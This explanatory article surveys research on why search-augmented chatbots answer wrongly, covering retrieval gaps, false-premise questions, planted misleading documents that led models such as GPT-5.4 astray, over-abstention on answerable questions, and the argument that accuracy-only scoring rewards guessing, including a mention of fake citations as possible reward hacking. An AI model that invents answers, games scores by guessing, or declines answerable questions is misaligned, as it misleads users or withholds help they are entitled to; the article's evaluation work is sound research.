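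The citations fit this explanation. For Hindi questions the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, though its lead was small, with 3.1% of the citations against 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the most cited Hindi outlet. Part of the gap also arose because BBC Hindi carried more local, transport and education stories, which were harder for the chatbots in every language. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought back more English pages than a user in India would see.

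Access to the BBC also varied. Grok 4 included a BBC link in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Stanford HAI attributes this at least partly to the BBC's restrictions on crawlers, which some AI companies obey more strictly than others. Claude still scored over 90%, so it must have found most of the facts elsewhere.

The researchers then sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject with different details, which the researchers call source divergence. Together these two causes account for 71.5% of the errors. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source. Other causes included overriding the evidence with prior beliefs (8.2%) and garbling a correct answer, for example by choosing the wrong letter (9.2%).

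### When the question contains a mistake

People often get a name or a date wrong when they ask about the news. To test how chatbots handle such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues put one false detail into each of 100 US and Canada questions and added a sixth answer option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". The four chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days.

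The researchers measured whether the chatbot pointed out or corrected the false detail in its reasoning, and whether it chose the correct option.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the mistake most often but came second on correct answers. On at least 25 of the 100 questions, it must have pointed out the mistake and still chosen a wrong option. After spotting a mistake, a chatbot still has to find what really happened or recognise that none of the proposed answers fits. Grok 4 chose correctly without pointing out the mistake on at least 11 questions. The researchers think this is because its searches often turned up the facts anyway.

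One question was based on the false premise that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84, and asked for his birth name. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died, and his father was born Jesse Louis Burns. That name was among the options, but the correct choice was "None of the above" because the question was about the son. A chatbot could therefore notice the mix-up, give the father's birth name and be marked wrong. GPT-5 accepted the premise and chose "Jesse Louis Jackson".

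A warning is useful even when the answer that follows is wrong, because it gives the user a reason to check. GPT-5 gave no such warning on 64% of the questions. These figures come from four days of English questions that a model had deliberately altered, so they are little help in estimating how often ordinary mistakes mislead chatbots. But they do show that a false detail can make a search go wrong from the start, because the model may look for pages that match it.

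### How many errors better search would remove

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the news study, suggests that improving retrieval may raise accuracy more than building larger models. The error counts partly support this. The six chatbots averaged 88.1%, and if better search had fixed every error in the two retrieval categories, they would have averaged about 96.6%.

But some of the answers counted as errors may be right. The study treats the BBC's figure as correct even when the question doesn't mention the BBC and other sources disagree. A better search engine would not resolve such disagreements. For example, one question asked for the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*. The BBC article gave about six million. Grok 4 took the figures for each season from Wikipedia, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million", which the study counted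 as wrong.

The researchers' classification of the errors is also open to doubt. Three language models voted on the cause of each error. All three agreed on 54.5% of the errors. On 9.4%, each model chose a different cause, and a fixed order of priority decided which one was recorded. No person checked a sample of their classifications. The paper gives two different lists of the judging models, and both include Gemini 3 Pro, one of the chatbots being tested.

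The researchers also did not classify the errors in the test without options, where the chatbots got about 30% of answers wrong. The BBC is a prominent source that other outlets follow closely, so facts from a small local newspaper may be much harder to find. "Retrieval" here includes the model's choice of queries and pages, so a more capable model might fix many retrieval errors with the same search engine.

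Three later studies looked at newer or different models, and their results differ on how much of the failure is due to search. Liu and colleagues took each wrong answer in their test of government information, gave the model the correct page and asked again. If the model then answered correctly, they checked whether it had searched the first time and whether the search had returned that page. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,243 failed attempts by eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) at hard questions that take many searches. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 144 hard questions about changing facts. They supplied the right evidence and reran the questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed.

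| Study | Questions | Share of errors involving a failure to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day news | 71.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Government services | 72.1% |
| Liang and colleagues | Hard questions needing many searches | 22.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Hard questions about changing facts | 27.8% (GPT-5.4), 23.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Much of the difference comes from the questions. Each government question had its answer on a single page, and once a model had that page, only 2.3% to 4.8% of the errors remained. Hu and colleagues chose questions for which the web holds many outdated or conflicting pages, so finding the right page was not enough. In 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures, the error came after the search, usually because other pages misled the model even though it had good evidence.

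The studies also count errors differently. Liu and colleagues' 72.1% of errors includes 34.5% in which the model never searched, so they can't know whether a search would have found the page. In the other 37.6%, the search didn't return the exact page, even if it returned another page with the same fact. Hu and colleagues accepted equivalent pages. They also allowed one error to have two causes, so their percentages add up to more than 100. Their sample was small. The published percentages and significance tests imply 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

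Whether a model finds the answer also depends on how much it searches. Among the agents that Liang and colleagues studied, those that searched and opened pages least had missed the decisive evidence in 29% to 33% of their failures, compared with 16% to 19% for those that did so most. Failures by the agents that searched most came more often from mishandling possible answers or ignoring a condition in the question. In a quarter of all failed attempts, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

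Search still matters even when it causes only a small share of errors. Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 different search tools for the same questions. It got 70.1% right with OpenAI's own search but 41.0% with Tavily, a search service for AI developers, which was worse than the 48.6% it got with no search. The quality of the results may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI may have trained the model to work well with its own tool. Still, a company that uses GPT-5.4's score with one search tool to predict its score with another could be wrong by almost 30 percentage points.

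## Whether the retrieved text is sufficient and true

A search may return a page on the right subject that doesn't answer the question, or that answers it clearly but wrongly. Telling a model to abstain when the text lacks an answer works fairly well, but it helps much less when the text contains a false answer, because nothing seems to be missing.

### A definition of sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined the idea precisely. A question Q has sufficient context C if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. Joren and colleagues left the correct answer out of the definition because an assistant deciding whether to reply has no answer key.

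Sufficiency is easy to confuse with relevance, entailment or truth. A passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the question, and it entails an answer if that answer follows from it. The table applies these terms to the Marlow adoption question, where the correct answer is 14 weeks.

| Passage | Relevant | Sufficient | Entails "14 weeks" | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adoption leave is on full pay." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
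| "An employee who adopts a child may take 14 weeks." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "An employee who adopts a child may take ten weeks." (old edition) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Text that entails a definite answer is always sufficient, even when that answer doesn't match the answer key, as the old edition shows. Someone can therefore judge whether text is sufficient without knowing the right answer, but that judgement doesn't establish whether the text is right.

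Joren and colleagues use a few hard cases to show when a text is sufficient. If someone asks where Bob was born, a text saying that his mother was born in New York is insufficient, because Bob may have been born somewhere else. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The model may combine facts from the text as long as it doesn't invent the link between them.

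Another example is the question "What sport does Mia play?" The text describes one Mia, from New York, who plays basketball and another, from California, who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this as sufficient because the text distinguishes the two and gives an answer for each. A good reply would mention both. An assistant that replied only "basketball" would be guessing which Mia the user meant, even though the context was sufficient.

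In the third case, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the retrieved text is "Ali lives in Paris". This is insufficient because there is a Paris in both France and Texas. It would be sufficient if the text also mentioned that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since no train runs from Texas to France. Many readers would assume France without the train detail, so careful people may disagree about borderline cases.

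Contradictory text also counts as insufficient unless it includes information that resolves the contradiction. If a search returns both editions of Marlow's handbook and neither has a date, the text doesn't establish whether the answer is 10 or 14 weeks. Either page alone would have been sufficient. Retrieving an extra passage can therefore make sufficient context insufficient, even when the extra passage is the correct one.

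### What models did with and without enough text

Joren and colleagues took 452 questions from FreshQA, which asks about changing facts and comes with hand-picked web pages, and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA, where many answers require combining several facts. Because there were so many cases, they used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label them from the question and text alone. It was right on 93% of 115 cases that people had labelled, but with a sample that small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

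According to the rater, 77.4% of the FreshQA questions had sufficient context, but only 44.6% of the Musique questions did. The researchers then sorted the models' replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Their results on the 115 human-labelled cases are the easiest to interpret, because the rater's mistakes can't affect them.

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
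|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Even with sufficient context, each model failed to give the correct answer in 14% to 18% of cases, and better search would not fix these failures. On HotpotQA, the failure rate with sufficient context was about 30% for Gemini and GPT-4o. Some of those failures occurred because the source text disagreed with the answer key, and others because the model combined the facts badly.

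On the three larger sets, the leading models were also right 35% to 62% of the time without sufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, since a model has an even chance on a yes-or-no question or one about which of two bands has more members. In other cases the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described this as a video game and said that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

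Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge explains most of these correct answers, though the models also correctly answered some questions they had failed without any text. The rater probably mislabelled a few of the cases. The rates in the table are much lower, at 10% to 23%, partly because the team chose hard questions that depended on the text. An assistant that abstained whenever its context was insufficient would lose many correct answers, so the team's method for deciding when to answer also uses the model's confidence.

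Models abstained less often when they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

A fall in abstentions isn't bad in itself, because the retrieved text makes many questions answerable. On FreshQA, where Gemini had abstained on every question, a model with no knowledge of its own that used the text perfectly would go from 100% abstentions to about 23%. Wrong answers given on insufficient context are better evidence of a problem, and Gemini gave them in 40.4% of the human-labelled cases.

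### Whether newer models still fill the gaps

All the models in that table date from May to August 2024. The closest recent test is by Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*. They gave 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 614 questions about radiology reports. Doctors had written the questions without seeing the reports, and 154 turned out to have no answer in them.

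Although instructed to mark such questions as unanswerable, the models still answered between 11.7% and 26.0% of them. Opus 5 answered 16.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15.6%. The models also wrongly declined between 5.7% and 20.2% of the answerable questions. The tasks and instructions differ too much from those in the 2024 study to show how far models have improved, but models still answer without evidence.

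Joren and colleagues classify each context as sufficient or insufficient, but real questions often have several parts. If a Marlow employee asks about the length of adoption leave, the rate of pay and the notice required, the handbook might cover only the first two. The context is then insufficient for the whole question, but a good assistant should still answer the first two parts.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested models with three-part questions on subjects such as immigration and university admissions. Given reference material and no instructions on how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material did not cover something. The rate fell to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 90% to 6% for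 Llama 3.1 8B.

This was a single-author pilot with only 30 cases, but the size of the effect suggests that much gap-filling depends on what the instructions allow. The remaining errors were subtler. In one, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and the model turned this into a flat "no". When Mohammadi regraded the same answers with a stronger model, the share of Haiku's covered parts with an added or exaggerated claim rose from 2% to 17%, so the weaker grader had missed most of these claims.

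Telling a model to use only the retrieved text can also stop it from answering questions it would otherwise get right. In the experiments by Fasolino, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no text at all. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from the context, it abstained on all 147 attempts. This is the right behaviour for a company assistant that should rely only on the company's files, but a drawback in a general assistant.

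### When the text is sufficient but false

An instruction to abstain when information is missing can't be expected to catch false information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the difference by asking the same questions with four kinds of context, each made up of five passages:

- supportive: all five places hold passages with the evidence, repeated if necessary
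- degraded: three places hold evidence and two hold related passages without the answer
- missing: all five passages are related to the question but lack the answer
- misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer and the other four lack the answer.

Software made misleading passages by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with something else of the same type. For a question asking who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of the passage unchanged. The software could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

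Setiawan tested three small models: Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When instructed to abstain if the context lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of questions when evidence was missing, but an average of 41.6% when it was misleading. The rate with misleading evidence ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

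When the passages were misleading, 63% of answers repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient before deciding lowered the average answer rate only slightly, to 37.8%.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, which is a strict standard. By the definition above, the altered passage is sufficient, so a model that answers from it is following the instruction. The models also had little reason to doubt the passages, since they could answer only 12% of these questions correctly without any text. A person who didn't know the song would probably also answer Anne Archer.

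Setiawan checked 200 of the altered passages and found that 13% made no sense, including one about a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and "Samuel Adams Brewery". Leaving these out hardly changed the results. Models abstained more often on HotpotQA, perhaps because its answers depend on several linked facts and changing one tends to make it inconsistent with the others. False passages misled models most when everything around the false detail still made sense.

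### Two conflict checks and what they cost

Setiawan also tested two ways of comparing the retrieved text with the model's parametric knowledge. Both first ask the model the question with and without the passages. If the model abstains when given the passages, the system abstains. If the model answers with the passages but has no answer without them, or gives one with a stated confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer based on the passages.

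When the model has a confident answer from memory, the two methods check it differently. One compares it with the answer based on the retrieved text and abstains if the two share too few words. The other uses a separate model, trained to recognise contradictions, to compare the answer from memory with each retrieved passage, and abstains if any passage contradicts it.

| Method | Misleading passages: answered | Supportive passages: answered | Supportive passages: correct answers lost |
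|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain only | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (starting point) |
| Compare the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Compare memory with passages | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column counts only questions the model had answered correctly under the plain instruction. Both checks cut the answers to misleading passages by about two thirds, but comparing the answers also discarded half of the correct ones. Many of these were lost because the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right, which is when retrieval is most useful.

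Whether a check is worth using depends on how common misleading passages are. If losing an answer on good text were as bad as giving an answer based on false text, comparing the two answers would be worthwhile only if more than about 62% of contexts were misleading. The threshold for comparing memory with the passages would be 47%. If an answer based on false text were ten times as bad as a lost answer, the thresholds would fall to about 14% and 8%. These rough estimates are somewhat too high because some of the lost answers were wrong anyway.

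In another experiment with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan replaced the model's answer from memory with the correct one before comparing it with the passages. The loss of correct answers on supportive text fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and protection against misleading text stayed about the same. A real assistant isn't given the correct answer, but the experiment suggests that poor memory, rather than the comparison itself, caused most of the loss on supportive text. Neither check can help when the model's memory contains the same error as the passage.

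### When the text contradicts what the model knows

A larger model knows more facts, so it should be better at spotting a false passage about something it learned in training. Lai and Huang (2026) tested this in *FutureBench* with 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, a model wrote a true passage, a false one and one without the answer. Some events happened before the tested models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data end) and others after.

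The baseline instructions warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. The Verify instructions told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or abstain. The table shows how often three of the models adopted the false answer.

| Model | Earlier events: baseline | Earlier events: Verify | Later events: baseline | Later events: Verify |
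|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |

Prior knowledge partly protected GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. But GPT-5.1 still adopted more than four in ten false answers about events from before its cutoff, and nearly all false answers about later events. Asking it to verify the passage worsened its results on the earlier events. It also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained more.

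The problem seems to be the second half of the Verify instruction, which gives the passage priority over what the model knows. When Lai and Huang gave the passage priority without asking for any check, on 902 of the later events, the models adopted even more false answers than under Verify. So the check helped a little, but for o4-mini the priority rule did far more harm than the check did good.

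They also warned the models that the passage might be misleading and told them to prefer their own knowledge. For the earlier events, these instructions recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had replaced with false ones, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. For later events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers. One weakness of the study is that Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the answers, and no person checked its grading.

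A rule that favours the model's own knowledge may suit questions about well-known events, but it would be a poor choice for Marlow, because the handbook should override anything the model learned in training. The company needs another way to find out when a page in its files is wrong.

Explicit conflict checks also involve a trade-off in larger models. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash state what the passage implied and what its own knowledge suggested, compare the two, identify the disputed claim and then decide. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1% on altered passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.2% on unaltered ones. At those rates, the check would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of passages were false. It raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on altered passages by only two to five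 points.

### Large models that can search again

An assistant can look for another source when a passage seems unreliable. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to have the correct passage alongside a misleading one. The study used multiple-choice questions that six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could already answer correctly without any text. The misleading passages were either false, or true but about a different year, place or person. For example, a model asked about California's minimum wage in January 2015 might receive the true figure for January 2016.

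| Context given to the model | True, but about something else | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading passage and correct passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

The percentages show how often the models switched to the wrong answer that the misleading passage supported. Adding the correct passage almost eliminated errors caused by true passages about something else. This is encouraging for cases like Marlow's Irish handbook, as long as its pages are clearly labelled as Irish. When the correct passage was paired with a false one, models chose the false answer in 38.1% of cases if the false passage came first and in 3.9% if the correct passage came first.

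Larger models don't always handle contradictory sources well either. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano often took one side when writing reports from sources that disagreed, even when told to be balanced. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction and abstained in every task with contradictory sources, but it declined 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5.

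All of these experiments gave models the text, whereas *DRNoise* (2026) let models search a collection of documents themselves, with up to 100 steps per task. In one of the 100 tasks, models had to find the supplier that had a current safety certificate and had made all its March deliveries on time. The answer, Brindle Components, followed from certificate records and delivery logs, but no document stated it outright. The researchers then added a short trade article that named a different supplier and ran the tasks again.

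| Model | Correct without the false documents | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Each task had only one false document, and all the true records were still there. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks in which it collected a complete set of evidence fell from 45 to 16.

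The researchers then tried several ways of helping GPT-5.4. In the single baseline run, it got 12 of the 100 tasks right with the false documents present.

| Change | Tasks correct |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Instruction to check summaries against the underlying records | 67 |
| One true document that states the answer directly | 63 |
| All the records supplied at once, without searching | 91 |

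GPT-5.4 could therefore work out most of the answers when it was given all the evidence. When it had to search, it often settled for a document that seemed to answer the question. The instruction about summaries worked well partly because it described the trap the researchers had set. The source of the false claim also mattered. Of the tasks that GPT-5.4 had solved before, it switched to the false answer in 54% when the claim came from an anonymous forum post. The figure was 84% for a trade article and about the same, 83%, for an official audit report.

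These tasks are harder than most everyday questions, for which a web page stating the correct answer is often easy to find. The researchers also wrote the records themselves, so the models could not rely on their training data. But commercial research tools make the same kind of mistake. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that research agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, sometimes adopted false conclusions from credible-looking documents. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

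Setiawan's result probably applies in part to large models. They resist false text better on subjects their training data covers, and they can catch an error if they search again and find a source that disagrees. They remain vulnerable on recent events and private documents, which their training data mostly lacks. The newest models in the false-text experiments, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are older than the best available in December 2026, so current error rates may be lower.

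More searching would not help Marlow if the only page on adoption leave in its files contained a typo. If section 7.3 listed 41 weeks instead of 14, every search would lead back to that page. The model might detect that 41 weeks is unusually long, but only someone who knew the company's actual policy could correct the error.

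## Why an assistant invents an answer

False text explains only some wrong answers. In the version of Marlow whose files lack the chapter on family leave, no passage gives a figure for adoption leave. If the assistant still replies "20 weeks", that figure must come from the model itself.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

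According to one explanation, training a model to imitate text leads it to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern. Companies then try to correct this, but on this account the tests they use give a model more credit for guessing than for admitting that it doesn't know.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Companies train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, the company adjusts the base model until it behaves like a helpful assistant. The first premise applies only to base models.

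A base model learns spelling and grammar well because the same patterns recur. But nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so the model can't work out a date that isn't in its training data. It has still learned that a date follows the words "was born on", so it supplies one.

A model could avoid all mistakes by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating accurate sentences from its training data. But it would be bad at imitating language in general, which is what pretraining rewards. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that a model which imitates language well will also produce errors. They did this by comparing writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

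Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can do the sorting if software looks up the probability it gives each statement and accepts those above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as valid or invalid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off with their total probability in the training text.

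A model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones also writes false statements, for two reasons. If it classifies a false statement as true, it gives that statement a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it classifies true statements as false, it gives them too little probability, and most of the remaining probability goes to false statements. The factor of 2 appears because true statements make up only half of the test.

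Take one person whose birthday the model has never seen. Leaving out leap years, there is one true date and 364 false ones. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It has then sorted every false statement correctly and every true one wrongly, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ one half. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the formula gives

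err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%

A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

Adding "I don't know" examples to the training text doesn't solve the problem of invented answers. A base model learns how often the people who wrote the text said they didn't know, which has little to do with the gaps in its own knowledge.

### What facts seen once reveal

Nobody can list the facts that are missing from a model's training data, but a method devised by Alan Turing estimates how common they are. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear in the notebook only once. Then about 20% of the next sightings will be of species not yet in the notebook.

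The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthdays don't appear at all. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of all these questions wrong. It may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their share of the data indicates how many others are missing.

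The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. The corrections can be large. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and 100 million guarantee about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a well-calibrated method that makes errors at roughly the rate sr, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

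The bound fits some familiar observations. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because each one appears many times in the training data. They are much more likely to get a date wrong if it appears in only one obituary. But models also invent references to books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues think this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

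Models can also make mistakes when they have all the information they need. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. A better model can avoid this kind of error, but it still can't deduce an unlisted birthday.

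### How much the statistical argument proves

*Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the bound Kalai and Vempala published in 2024 becomes uninformative once the training data is large enough, which might suggest that collecting more text could end fabrication. They removed this dependence on size only by adding an assumption about the probabilities of facts.

In the 2025 version, the corrections shrink as the data grows, but the proof assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to every other. Few real facts are that arbitrary. A company is more likely to offer 14 weeks of adoption leave than 53, so a model that has never seen Marlow's handbook will guess right more often than chance. The theorem applies best to facts such as birthdays and reference numbers, and less well to a policy that resembles many others. The revised version of the argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating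 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns have largely confirmed the link between fabrication, facts seen once and calibration.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that fabrication is inevitable for any model a computer can run. Its simplest proof numbers all such models and all questions, then defines the right answer to each question as something the model with the same number does not output. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

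But this proof also counts "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues argue that only base models have to fabricate. A program that answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never fabricate. Both results can be true, because a model that can't answer every question can still decline the rest.

Post-training can move a model away from simply imitating text, and it reduces fabrication. The first premise therefore explains where the tendency to fabricate comes from, but not why it persists in finished assistants.

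### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a blank earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades conversations from one to ten. An honest "I don't know" might score three or four under its grading guide, while a fair answer with some fabricated details scores five or six.

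They propose giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or three points. The 2025 version gives the penalty as two, but the formula gives three. Answering with 60% confidence therefore has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

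| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the safe load of a lift. If the test states the threshold, the same model can guess freely in a quiz and decline to answer when a mistake would do serious harm.

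In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues show how scoring by accuracy can favour the worse guesser. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first with no added instructions and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
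| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

If only accuracy counts, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain.

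They also tried a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct without the check | Correct with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
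| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A company that looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds. If each error loses one point, the check improves every score.

Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

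### Do tests really shape the models?

These experiments show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but not that this reward made the models guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause fabrication but says they set the wrong incentives. Kalai and colleagues argue that companies use test scores to choose their data, model designs and training methods, so a preference for guessing can enter at many points.

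A model may fabricate an answer because it can't recall a fact or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them by experiment. The study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to recall an answer to either kind, but the honest reply differs.

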